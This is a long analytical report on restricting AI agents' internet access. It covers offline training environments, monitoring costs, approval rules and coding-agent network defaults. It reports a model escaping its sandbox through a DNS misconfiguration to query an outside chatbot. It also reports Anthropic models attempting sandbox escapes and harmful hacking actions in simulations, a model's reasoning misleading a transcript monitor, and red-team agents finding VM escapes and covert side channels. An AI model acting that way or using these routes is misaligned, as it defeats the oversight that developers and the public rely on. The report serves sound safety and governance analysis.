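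Live internet access is much harder to replace for the literature review. A package mirror contains no history journals. The cache is more useful, but it may lack the recent work the historian asked for. OpenAI recommends its offline search for stable web research, but not for work that needs real-time freshness, a guaranteed web address or evidence fit for an audit.

A review that relies on a cache misses a larger share of papers when more of them are new. If the cache holds 95% of papers more than three months old and 40% of newer ones, a ten-year review of 200 papers, five of them new, would miss about 13, or 6%. A six-month review of 20 papers, half of them new, would miss six or seven, about a third, and could get the state of the field wrong as a result.

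An agent without internet access may not notice that a source is missing. A missing package stops the installation with an error, but when a paper is missing from the cache, the search still returns other papers. The agent can't tell whether nobody has written about the subject or nobody stored a copy. A historian relying on the agent may then publish a claim that her subject is unstudied.

The historian can recover much of the value by searching the bibliographic databases herself and giving the agent the papers, which it can read and compare without network access. OpenAI suggests something similar when a page isn't in the cache: uploading the source or pasting its text. The searching would take her perhaps an afternoon, and the agent could no longer follow a footnote to a paper she hadn't thought of. That seems reasonable for a review of 20 papers, but for a review of 2,000 she would be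 doing most of the agent's job.

### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI has tried the cached option on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 23, 2026) describes an "offline world", a large collection of indexed and stored web content that the company's most advanced models use during training instead of real sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep the browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments their tasks require, but may communicate only with authorised agents. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), models can still learn to browse, search and use applications.

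A research agent can learn much of what it needs from a collection like this. It can practise turning a question into a search, choosing among the results, following links, comparing two pages that disagree, and giving up on a poor source, none of which requires interacting with the page's owner.

Stored pages can't respond to input, however. A court archive's server builds a new page for each name someone searches, and nobody can store the results for every name in advance. Changing prices, expiring logins and forms that reject a postcode also depend on a working server. OpenAI could build simulated sites for some of these, but a simulated shop fails only in the ways its programmers included, and a model might learn the simulation's quirks. If a police website is obviously a copy, it's also harder to test whether a model would file a false tip. In Anthropic's September replication, its models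 recognised that the internet was simulated.

### The September escape

OpenAI already had an offline environment when a model got out of it on September 20. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* describes a task that nobody would have classed as dangerous, which was to identify a person from biographical details and hints in something the person had written. When the agent's search tool didn't supply the answer, it tried other search engines and found them blocked. It then discovered a DNS misconfiguration that let it send questions to an outside chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, and the chatbot replied "Paris".

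The stored pages may have lacked the answer, or the question may have been hard. Either way, the pages weren't enough for the agent to complete the task, and it went looking for the live web. A gap in the cache can therefore have worse consequences than the poorer answer teams usually expect. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a laboratory can reduce the risk by checking that its stored pages contain the answer before it sets the question, much as Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that a hacking exercise has a solution.

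After the escape, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on October 1. It hasn't resumed training the model involved. OpenAI stopped because its denial of access had failed, though the lost days could still be blamed on the policy of denying access. If OpenAI had given the model open access from the start, it might have lost no days, or it might have had another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

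### Why some connections stayed open

OpenAI blocked its models' internet access but didn't disconnect the computers that run them. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that some monitoring and testing processes still need outside connections, and that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* lists metrics, logging and authentication among the connections OpenAI kept after the Hugging Face incident. Researchers need metrics to see whether a run is going well, and authentication to prove who they are before they change it. Logs also have to be sent outside the environment to keep them safe from the agent.

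OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the training environment, and they found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services that gave them limited internet access. Its researchers had told the agents to break out and, according to ynet, given them technical information, so the result is better evidence of how secure the environment was than of what a model would do unprompted. The company has since patched the software and tightened the network rules. It also says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without its monitors noticing.

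Cutting these last connections would create a safety problem of its own if it meant losing the logs. Even a team with one agent and one sandbox has to choose between dropping the outside log, which seals the machine but prevents anyone from following its activity until the run ends, and keeping the log while making sure the agent can't use the connection for anything else. A logging service that accepts records and returns nothing useful gives an agent less access than most connections do, but an agent that can write to the log can still send data to whoever reads it.

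OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. This presumably refers only to traffic that models could use, unless OpenAI has changed how it supervises its runs since October.

### Does training on stored pages work?

OpenAI says its models don't need the live internet for training or for "most evaluation". It also sells agents that browse for their users, so it would have a strong commercial reason to restore access if training on stored web pages were ruining those agents. It was still training without live access in November, which is some evidence that stored pages are a good enough substitute.

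The fact that training continued is weak evidence about how much the models lose without the open internet, though. A company might accept a somewhat worse browsing agent in exchange for fewer break-ins, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. In a later article, InfoCom calls it uncertain whether stored content and simulations will work as well as the open internet.

Researchers outside OpenAI collected a set of web pages once, generated all their training searches from it offline, and trained a research agent that outperformed agents built on larger models, both offline and on the live web. So skills learned on stored pages can carry over to real sites. But measuring OpenAI's loss would require comparing such an agent with an identical model trained on the live web.

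The phrase "most evaluation" also implies that stored pages won't work for some tests. These probably include any test of how a finished agent handles sites that change while it uses them.

### What the laboratories say they paid

OpenAI says that its stricter security after the Hugging Face incident required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total. It first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited path for executing code fairly quickly, and decided case by case which other work could resume. On August 18, about a month after OpenAI discovered the attack, a significant number of the workloads for Astra, its next major model, had still not been moved to the new environments.

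OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the shutdown had evidently affected some of that work too. Testing whether a model behaves well with tools requires the same clusters and tools as any other experiment. A blanket refusal therefore delays some of the research that would help a laboratory decide whether refusal is necessary.

The company also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored (running a model rather than updating it), though this varies a lot between workloads. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the figure as an extra 20% burden on aspects of training, which a reader could easily mistake for 20% of the whole training budget. If a training run uses 1,000 units of compute, including 600 for monitored inference, monitoring adds 120 units, or 12%.

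That money pays for several layers of monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators check the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs of problems such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the concern surfacing. Detection worked in the September escape. The alert came in about 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it about three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't work as expected, people were unsure whether to end the run, and the agent kept going for roughly another two and a half hours.

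OpenAI pays for monitoring while its models are offline, and a model with open access would need at least as much, so monitoring isn't really a cost of denying access. Fortune reported an estimate by experts that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That is a cost of an escape, so it belongs on the other side of the comparison. The attacks on OpenAI's own containment, which used hundreds of billions of tokens, are a cost of enforcing denial. A fair estimate of what denial costs would include those attacks, the delays and the upkeep of the stored web, and leave out the investigation and most of the monitoring.

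Product delays are harder to attribute to denied internet access. OpenAI said in November that its requirements slow model releases, but those requirements also include safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment, so it is unknown how much of the delay comes from the lack of live internet.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It later decided to drop some public evaluations and move others offline, which may hamper its testing for longer. Researchers can't directly compare a model tested on stored pages this year with one tested on the live web last year, because the test has changed along with the model.

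Anthropic could fix part of this problem by running an old model on the new offline test. If that model scored 70 on the live version and 64 offline, the change of test probably accounts for about six points, and a new model's 68 offline would correspond to something like 74 live. This correction assumes that the missing pages lower both models' scores equally, but a newer model that is better at searching might lose more because it gains more from the live web. The correction also doesn't help with the evaluations that Anthropic has dropped.

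### Objections to disconnection

In October 2026, 499 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. According to InfoCom, the letter asks organisations that develop, run or test such models to disconnect them from the internet as the initial default. It attributes the recent break-ins partly to basic security failures that better test environments could have prevented.

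Two people with experience inside OpenAI have explained why cutting AI systems off from the internet is harder than it sounds. TechCrunch reported both objections, which UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* relays. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or wherever they are. He called this a huge overhead and doubted that the security benefit would justify it for a company acting alone.

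An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September that his posts routinely drew comments asking why the company couldn't just unplug its models. He replied that training runs need many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments. Sandboxing all of that is therefore not simple.

The offline world avoids much of the overhead Adler objected to. He was describing a data centre with no connection at all, whereas OpenAI cut off the models' web access but let its researchers keep working remotely. This gave it much of the protection without making researchers travel to Iowa. But the connections it kept for running and supervising experiments are the same kind that its red-teaming agents found ways to abuse, so removing the remaining risk may require roughly the overhead Adler described. Whether that is justified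 depends on how well the patched services resist further abuse, which nobody outside OpenAI can judge yet.

His worry about acting alone is also somewhat less justified now, because Anthropic cut live internet access from its internal evaluations about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. The two measures cover different work, and a third laboratory could still gain by training on the open web, but OpenAI isn't the only one accepting this kind of disadvantage.

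The engineer's objection holds up better. A misconfigured DNS setting let the model out on September 20, and such mistakes are to be expected when thousands of people keep changing the environments. OpenAI's slow migration, one workload at a time, also supports him. But he argued only that disconnection is difficult, not that it is impossible or a bad idea. A month later, his employer announced that it had removed live access from all frontier training.

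Most engineering teams have far less to disconnect. The developer's company doesn't have thousands of training environments, and she can take an agent offline without any researchers having to move to Iowa. The company couldn't build its own copy of the web, but it can run a package mirror and use a provider's cached search. Together these provide most of what an agent needs to upgrade a library, but little of what it needs to review last month's papers.

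## How much evidence is enough

For a single request, an approver can compare the value of access with the expected damage from misuse that nobody stops. A team that runs an agent thousands of times needs a rule that also accounts for how small risks add up and for the damage misuse can do even when a monitor stops it.

### A rule for many runs

Access is worth granting if

V > n · p · [(1 − d) · L + d · l].

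The terms are:

- V: the value of access, over all the runs together, beyond what the best substitute would provide. For a library upgrade, the substitute might be a package mirror.
- n: the number of runs the grant covers.
- p: the chance that a run includes an out-of-scope action, meaning one that the agent's task and instructions don't authorise.
- d: the chance that a monitor or a person stops the action in time, if it happens.
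- L: the average loss from an action that nobody stops in time.
- l: the average loss from an action that somebody does stop, such as the hours spent investigating it.

Multiplying n by p gives the average number of runs that go wrong, and the part in brackets is the average loss from each of those runs. Both losses have to include harm to outsiders. The team should measure V with the monitor running, because false alarms interrupt useful work too.

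Even a perfect monitor leaves a loss of n · p · l. If the monitor stops one action every hour and each takes a day to investigate, the investigations alone could outweigh the benefit of access.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company wants to give its agents live internet access for 10,000 runs. It has tested the agents in 1,000 runs, and its reviewers found no out-of-scope actions. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

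p can be above zero even after a clean test. If p were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher p would make that chance smaller, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on p. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this bound.

At that rate, 10,000 runs would contain 30 out-of-scope actions on average. If d is 0.9, the monitor stops 27 of them in time, leaving three. If an unstopped action takes 500 hours to fix and a stopped one takes five, the expected loss is 3 × 500 + 27 × 5, or 1,635 hours. If live access saves 15 minutes a run, V is 2,500 hours, which is more than the expected loss, so the company should grant access.

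L is usually the hardest number to estimate, but the approver doesn't need an exact value. In this example, the answer changes only if an unstopped action causes an average loss of more than about 790 hours. A leaked customer database could easily cause a loss that large, while a misfiled form probably wouldn't.

The 95% confidence level is a choice about the standard of proof. At 99%, the same evidence gives an upper bound of about 0.46% and an expected loss of just over 2,500 hours, so an approver who requires that level would narrowly refuse the same agents.

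Running the agents less often may not change the comparison, because V falls along with the risk, but it limits the damage from a bad estimate. If the true rate is 5%, a first batch of 20 runs would contain about one out-of-scope action, while the full 10,000 runs would contain about 500.

### When a clean test misleads

The calculation assumes that the reviewers would have noticed any violation in the test. If their detector misses half of all violations, a clean result shows only that *detectable* violations are rarer than 0.3%, so the bound on all violations doubles to 0.6%. The 10,000 runs could then contain 60 out-of-scope actions, six of them unstopped. The expected loss would be 3,270 hours, so the company should now refuse access.

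If the company also uses this detector as its live monitor, d can't be higher than 0.5, so at least 30 of the 60 actions go unstopped and the expected loss rises to more than 15,000 hours. A team can estimate its detector's miss rate by planting known violations in the test transcripts and counting how many the detector misses.

Similar runs also provide less evidence than the same number of varied runs. If the 1,000 runs were 50 tasks repeated 20 times each, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the company has only 50 independent results. The upper bound then rises to nearly 6%, or about 580 violations in 10,000 runs. Four of the six break-ins in Anthropic's July incidents, for example, came from repeats of one exercise.

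A new model can make old results nearly useless. In September, Anthropic tested eight of its models in two kinds of simulation, and the table shows results for six of those models. One kind of simulation was the hacking exercise that replicates the Mythos 5 incident. The other consisted of ordinary coding and data tasks that the model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in the coding tasks |
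|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A team that tested Opus 4.8 on the hacking exercise and then switched to Mythos 5 would have more than doubled its rate of harmful actions. The kind of task matters as much as the model. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in the coding tasks, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. These rates are too high to use as p, because Anthropic designed the simulations to provoke misbehaviour, but the differences between them are still a good reason to retest after changing the model or the task.

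However many times an agent passes a test, the results don't show how it will behave in situations the test leaves out. Until this year's incidents, Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real.

### What the laboratories require

Anthropic and OpenAI state their conditions mostly in words.

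| Policy | Work it covers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused research runs that execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | OpenAI decides that the individual workload can safely resume |
| Anthropic, August 31 | Cybersecurity evaluations that need the internet | Anthropic and the tester find that they can reliably detect and halt out-of-scope runs |
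| Anthropic, October 9 | Live access in all internal evaluations | Anthropic establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable |
| OpenAI, October 23 | Live access in frontier training | Improved safeguards justify broader access |

Anthropic's August rule makes offline testing the default and allows exceptions based only on d. Focusing on d makes sense in a cybersecurity evaluation, where the testers need the model to be persistent and can't expect p to be low. But "reliably" could mean many things. In the invented example, a monitor that stops 90% of violations lets three through, while one that stops 99.9% would probably let none through.

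The rule was a large change from earlier practice. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Those reviews came too late to stop a violation, so d was close to zero for those evaluations. Anthropic now expects testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They must also run a monitor that has been given the exercise's scope, alerts a person to any violation, and ends the run.

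OpenAI's requirements depend more on the model. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says it requires monitoring whenever it trains them with reinforcement learning (rewarding them for good results) or evaluates them with tools. On August 7, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Its strictest security rules apply to Astra, its specialised cyber models and all other cyber work.

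A model that is better at hacking can do more damage, which raises L in the rule, and may be better at evading a monitor, which lowers d. A test record that justified access for last year's model may therefore be too weak for this year's, even if p hasn't changed. OpenAI's post lists the controls a workload needs, including stronger sandboxes around model-written code, but it doesn't specify how much remaining risk is acceptable once they are in place.

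OpenAI also has a rule for stopping a run. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue.

In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it assesses requests to turn on internet access or lower safeguards, partly in response to the UK AI Security Institute's test on the live internet. OpenAI attributes two of the 19 unsanctioned actions in that test to GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 was not responsible for all of them. The institute had named the systems that were in and out of scope but hadn't explained how the agents could use the internet. An approver could have noticed that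 omission by reading the prompt.

### From alert to stop

The probability d is the chance that an alert comes in time multiplied by the chance that somebody then stops the run before the damage. If the first is 95% and the second is 50%, d is only about 48%. A laboratory that reports only how well its detector works leaves out the second chance.

OpenAI's response to the September 20 escape failed on the second part because the run continued for more than two hours, even though the alert came within minutes. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, the agent sent at least 20 queries to the outside chatbot. If the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI's August rule gave its staff 30 minutes.

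The agent asked harmless questions, so the delay did little damage. An agent that had found a database could have copied it in that time. With the same monitor and staff, d can therefore be high for slow harms and near zero for fast ones, so an approver should ask which kind the requested connection makes possible.

The UK institute's evaluation began on July 25, but its security monitoring didn't detect the unusual data transfers until July 28. The institute then contained the activity in about an hour. OpenAI's account doesn't give the date of the first unsanctioned action, so the detection delay may have been much shorter than three days.

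After the September escape, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick patch and restart training. Correcting the faulty DNS setting lowers p by closing that route out of the sandbox. But it doesn't fix an automatic stop that doesn't work or staff uncertainty about whether to end a run, both of which affect d.

A team can measure this second part with unannounced drills, in which someone triggers a realistic alert and the team records how long the run continues. The team can also have runs end automatically a set time after an alert, unless a named person has marked the alert as false. False alarms would then end some good runs, which lowers V, but a confused reviewer could no longer leave an agent online for two hours.

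### How well the monitors work

In September, Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the three July incidents to see which would have caught them. It reports that the blocking monitors it had built since July caught the behaviour "reliably", but gives no rate. It gives more detail about monitors it had built for other purposes.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
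|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode in Claude Code: share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor: share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged the incident; no rate given |

These shares aren't values of d, because the cyber classifiers end a session at the first flagged turn and an agent has to get past them on every turn. If an attack takes ten turns and each has an independent 40% chance of being flagged, the classifiers catch it more than 99% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier that misses one step of an attack may miss similar steps for the same reason. If an agent does harm in a single step, such as submitting a false police tip, there is only one chance to catch it.

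Auto mode instead blocks an action, gives the agent a reason, and lets it continue. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident from the blocked actions, the model generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried again with small changes and ran into more blocks. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have prevented harm in these two incidents, but its testing was limited. It is less confident about the internal research model, perhaps because that model's attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

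The cyber classifiers also show why a high detection rate isn't enough. They flag a hacking exercise within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they would block most of the legitimate work, so an approver who required them would effectively be refusing the evaluation.

The offline monitor's result for Mythos 5 is more worrying. This monitor is a Claude model that reads transcripts after the fact, including the agent's written reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the same actions. But removing the reasoning doesn't always work, because in the research model's transcript the monitor detected the harm only where the reasoning described it. Running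 the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have flagged all three incidents.

The decision rule multiplies p by an average d, and this failure also makes that shortcut less reliable. The runs in which an agent reasons its way to a harmful action may be the same runs in which its reasoning misleads the monitor. Teams need to know how often the monitor catches real violations, which may be much less often than it catches easy planted ones.

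OpenAI has reported that its production safeguards cut one harmful tendency more than 100-fold, but it has not described the techniques. The number of violations left depends on how common the tendency was before. If it appeared in 10% of runs, a 100-fold cut would still leave ten cases in 10,000 runs. Without knowing the techniques, outsiders also can't judge whether the result would carry over to training or to hacking tests, where laboratories often turn production safeguards off.

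### The October cutoffs

Both laboratories withdrew access on much less evidence than they now want before restoring it. In July, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations because Claude might have reached the internet. The difference makes sense because a pause is easier to reverse than a leak.

According to The Tribune, Anthropic's published evidence for lifting its October 9 cutoff is that its new tools stopped every case in its report. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of cases. If a monitor stops 20 out of 20, the 95% lower bound on d, the probability that it stops a given case, is about 86%. Showing that d is at least 90% takes 29 successes without a failure, and showing that it is at least 99% takes about 300. These figures assume that future misbehaviour will resemble the test cases.

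OpenAI has been more specific about containment than about restoring access. In its October 23 statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI said that agents it set to attack its training environment found ways to escape virtual machines and discovered hardware side channels through which agents could communicate secretly. OpenAI now includes such red-teaming (simulated attacks), run with a lot of computing power, in the safety cases that determine whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed.

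OpenAI's claim that the agents found no easy, unnoticed route to the internet does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. If an agent takes an easy route and the monitors notice, someone still has to stop it in time, which did not happen in September. According to IANS, OpenAI now requires limits on an agent to hold even against its sustained and sophisticated attempts to get around them. The reported result alone would not meet that standard.

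These tests help OpenAI decide whether it can safely train models *offline*. Its condition for live access is that improvements in safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what those improvements would look like. The policy was still in force in November.

The US government doesn't appear to have set a test either. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president promoted working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord is voluntary, and OpenAI says that under it the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. After Anthropic disclosed what Claude had done on government websites, the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS, which gives no condition for reconnecting them.

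### Should there be a measurable test?

Critics can fairly object that both laboratories have set a burden of proof without a standard of proof. Each has to show that its safeguards are good enough, but it also decides what "enough" means, possibly after seeing the results. Both have a commercial reason to want live access back. If either restored access now, outsiders couldn't tell whether its monitors had improved or it had just stopped waiting for them to improve. Conrad Stosz, who works on AI governance, has called for independent verification. An outside verifier would also need an agreed standard, because it can't check a claim as vague as "reliable".

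There are good reasons not to commit to a single number, though. This year's incidents kept revealing new kinds of failure. If Anthropic had written a test in August, it would probably have concentrated on break-ins and sandbox escapes, and a model could have passed it while still sending false tips or using link shorteners. Engineers can also tune a monitor to pass a fixed test without making it much better at catching anything else. A published threshold might oblige a laboratory to reconnect its models just as its researchers had found a new reason to worry.

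Given these objections, passing a test shouldn't be enough to restore access, but it could still be required. A laboratory could publish minimum requirements and keep the right to refuse access even when they are met. For example, it might promise not to restore live access until its monitor has stopped 29 out of 29 new violations written by outsiders and its staff have ended every run in a series of surprise drills within ten minutes. If it found another kind of failure, it could add a requirement and explain why. It would have to announce any lowering of the requirements before running the test.

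Such a commitment could still be too strict, because one missed violation among the 29 would keep every model offline, including those doing harmless work. A laboratory could instead restore access in stages, starting with agents that only read pages and have no credentials, for which L is small. It could require much more evidence before connecting a model it has told to attack something.

### Who checks the numbers

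Outside reviewers have started work at both companies, but mostly on other questions. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it an initial eight weeks to investigate the break-ins. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This could reveal past violations that Anthropic's own searches missed, and so improve the estimate of p.

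OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that study how AI models behave. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The monitoring assessment is the closest thing yet to an outside estimate of d.

Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will test, including that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Anthropic's results suggest that a monitor can fail even when the reasoning is detectable. Mythos 5's reasoning was in the transcript, but it persuaded the monitor that nothing was wrong.

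Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI controls too much of the process. The company chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. OpenAI also concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed. The blogger thezvi thinks all four organisations are good choices, but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees.

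Apollo's publishing terms are better than this criticism suggests. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. The limits on Apollo's access are a more serious problem. They weaken favourable findings more than unfavourable ones, because a fault Apollo finds is real despite the limits, but when it finds none, the evidence may be in a file or conversation that OpenAI didn't make available.

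Anthropic promises broader access, but to a firm with closer business ties to the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, which will work through its AI business Faculty and have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic says it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

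Evaluators also need enough time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. For a decision about internet access, a verifier could use its time better by checking fewer things. It would need the number of test runs and distinct tasks, the detector's results on violations that the verifier had planted, and the time of each alert and stop, taken from a log that the laboratory can't edit. It could then calculate its own bounds on p and d and compare them with the laboratory's.

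## Who approves access in daily work

Outside evaluators suit decisions that a laboratory makes a few times a year. But a developer's agent can run into a blocked host several times in one afternoon, and its work waits until somebody answers. The user can decide at a prompt, an administrator can set a policy in advance, or an automated reviewer (a second program, usually a language model) can judge the agent's requests.

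### Three approvers

| Approver | Information available | Time to decide | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at a prompt | The task and the data on the machine, but often little about the host | Seconds, or hours if away | Approves without reading |
| Administrator | The company's systems and rules, but not the task | None during the run, but a change to the policy can take days | Writes a rule that is too broad or too narrow |
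| Automated reviewer | The proposed action, the user's messages and a written policy | Seconds, at any hour | Misjudges what the user agreed to |

When the checkout agent requests access to the payment company's test service, the developer can tell whether the request makes sense because she asked for the repair, but she may not know who owns the hostname. An administrator could have looked up the owner, but he wrote his list in the spring and doesn't know about the repair.

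An allowlist written in advance can be both too broad and too narrow. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* gives a sample allowlist for an agent that browses the web. One entry covers everything under amazonaws.com, and AWS warns that this includes public storage buckets and other endpoints that its customers host there. Another entry covers AWS's documentation site, but its pages may not load fully until the administrator also allows two domains that deliver parts of them. One of those is cloudfront.net, which many other companies use, so allowing it also gives the agent access to their content.

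OpenAI (2026) combines all three approvers when its own staff use Codex. Administrators allow expected destinations and block a few others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com. An unfamiliar domain needs approval, which an automated reviewer can give if the risk is low or the user has clearly authorised the action. Users can also give approval themselves, either once or for the rest of the session.

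### Defaults in three coding agents

The product's defaults determine how often someone has to approve a connection, and vendors change them frequently. The table draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and guide to cloud tasks for Codex, Anthropic's sandbox documentation and *Configure cloud environments* for Claude Code, and GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025). GitHub's description is the oldest and the most likely to be out of date.

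| Product and date of description | Reachable during setup | Reachable during work | Who adds a destination, and how | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine, June 2026 | No separate setup phase | Nothing from commands; web search uses a cache | The user approves a command or edits the configuration; administrators can impose domain rules | Approval decisions, if someone turns on log export |
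| Codex cloud, May 2026 | The whole internet | Nothing | Whoever configures the environment picks a preset list or adds domains | A work log for the user to check |
| Claude Code on the user's machine, October 2026 | No separate setup phase | Sandbox off (the default): whatever the machine can reach, subject to permission rules. Sandbox on: no domain until someone allows it | The user, at a prompt or in a settings file; a classifier in auto mode; administrators can lock the list | The refused host, in the command's output |
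| Claude Code cloud, July 2026 | Package registries, GitHub, cloud services and other listed domains | The same list | Users edit their own environments; owners and administrators edit shared ones | The hostnames requested |
| Copilot coding agent, July 2025 | Outside the firewall's control | GitHub's recommended list | Whoever controls the repository's settings adds hosts there | A warning on the pull request if the firewall blocks a request |

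In Codex cloud, a person only has to decide whether to allow hosts that the agent needs after setup. According to OpenAI, anyone who grants that access can limit it to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web methods meant for reading. Claude Code's cloud version allows the same list of hosts throughout, so an agent can install a missing library halfway through a repair without asking anyone.

Anthropic calls that list "Trusted", but it includes every subdomain of amazonaws.com, the entry that AWS warns about. An agent that follows hidden instructions could try to send a file to a stranger's storage bucket, and nobody would be asked to approve it. Anthropic's security proxy also filters content and might stop the upload, but a team with sensitive code would still do better to choose the "Custom" level and list the few hosts it needs.

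Administrators can enforce only some of these settings. In Claude Code's cloud version, they can offer everyone a strict shared environment, but members also keep their personal environments, and Anthropic provides no central allowlist for all environments. On users' own machines, administrators can make Claude Code block every unlisted domain without prompting the user. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that developers could still exempt chosen commands from the sandbox. By October, if an administrator turned off retries outside the sandbox, Claude Code also ignored exemptions from a project's own files.

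Codex gives administrators more control. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes central lists of allowed and denied domains. These lists don't grant access while the sandbox keeps the network off. Administrators can also list the permission profiles, or sets of sandbox limits, that users may choose. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that Codex then refuses any profile not on the list, including those added in later versions. This applies default-deny to the settings, so a software update can't widen access without the administrator's agreement.

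An old approval can allow a new request without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer once told Claude Code to run every `curl` command without asking. Months later, the sandbox blocks a `curl` request to an unlisted host, and Claude retries it outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that the old rule also approves the retry, so the command runs without a prompt. The developer can prevent this by adding a rule that always requires a prompt for such retries.

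### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people read the prompts. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, someone who judges every request correctly approves 97%, and so does someone who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random. A high rate can also be consistent with careful review, since Codex's automated reviewer examines every request it gets and approves about 99% of them.

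Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they evidently read those. But the comparison with command requests is weaker than it looks, because users might reject a plan for being clumsy or missing the point, while a request to run one command gives them much less to disagree with.

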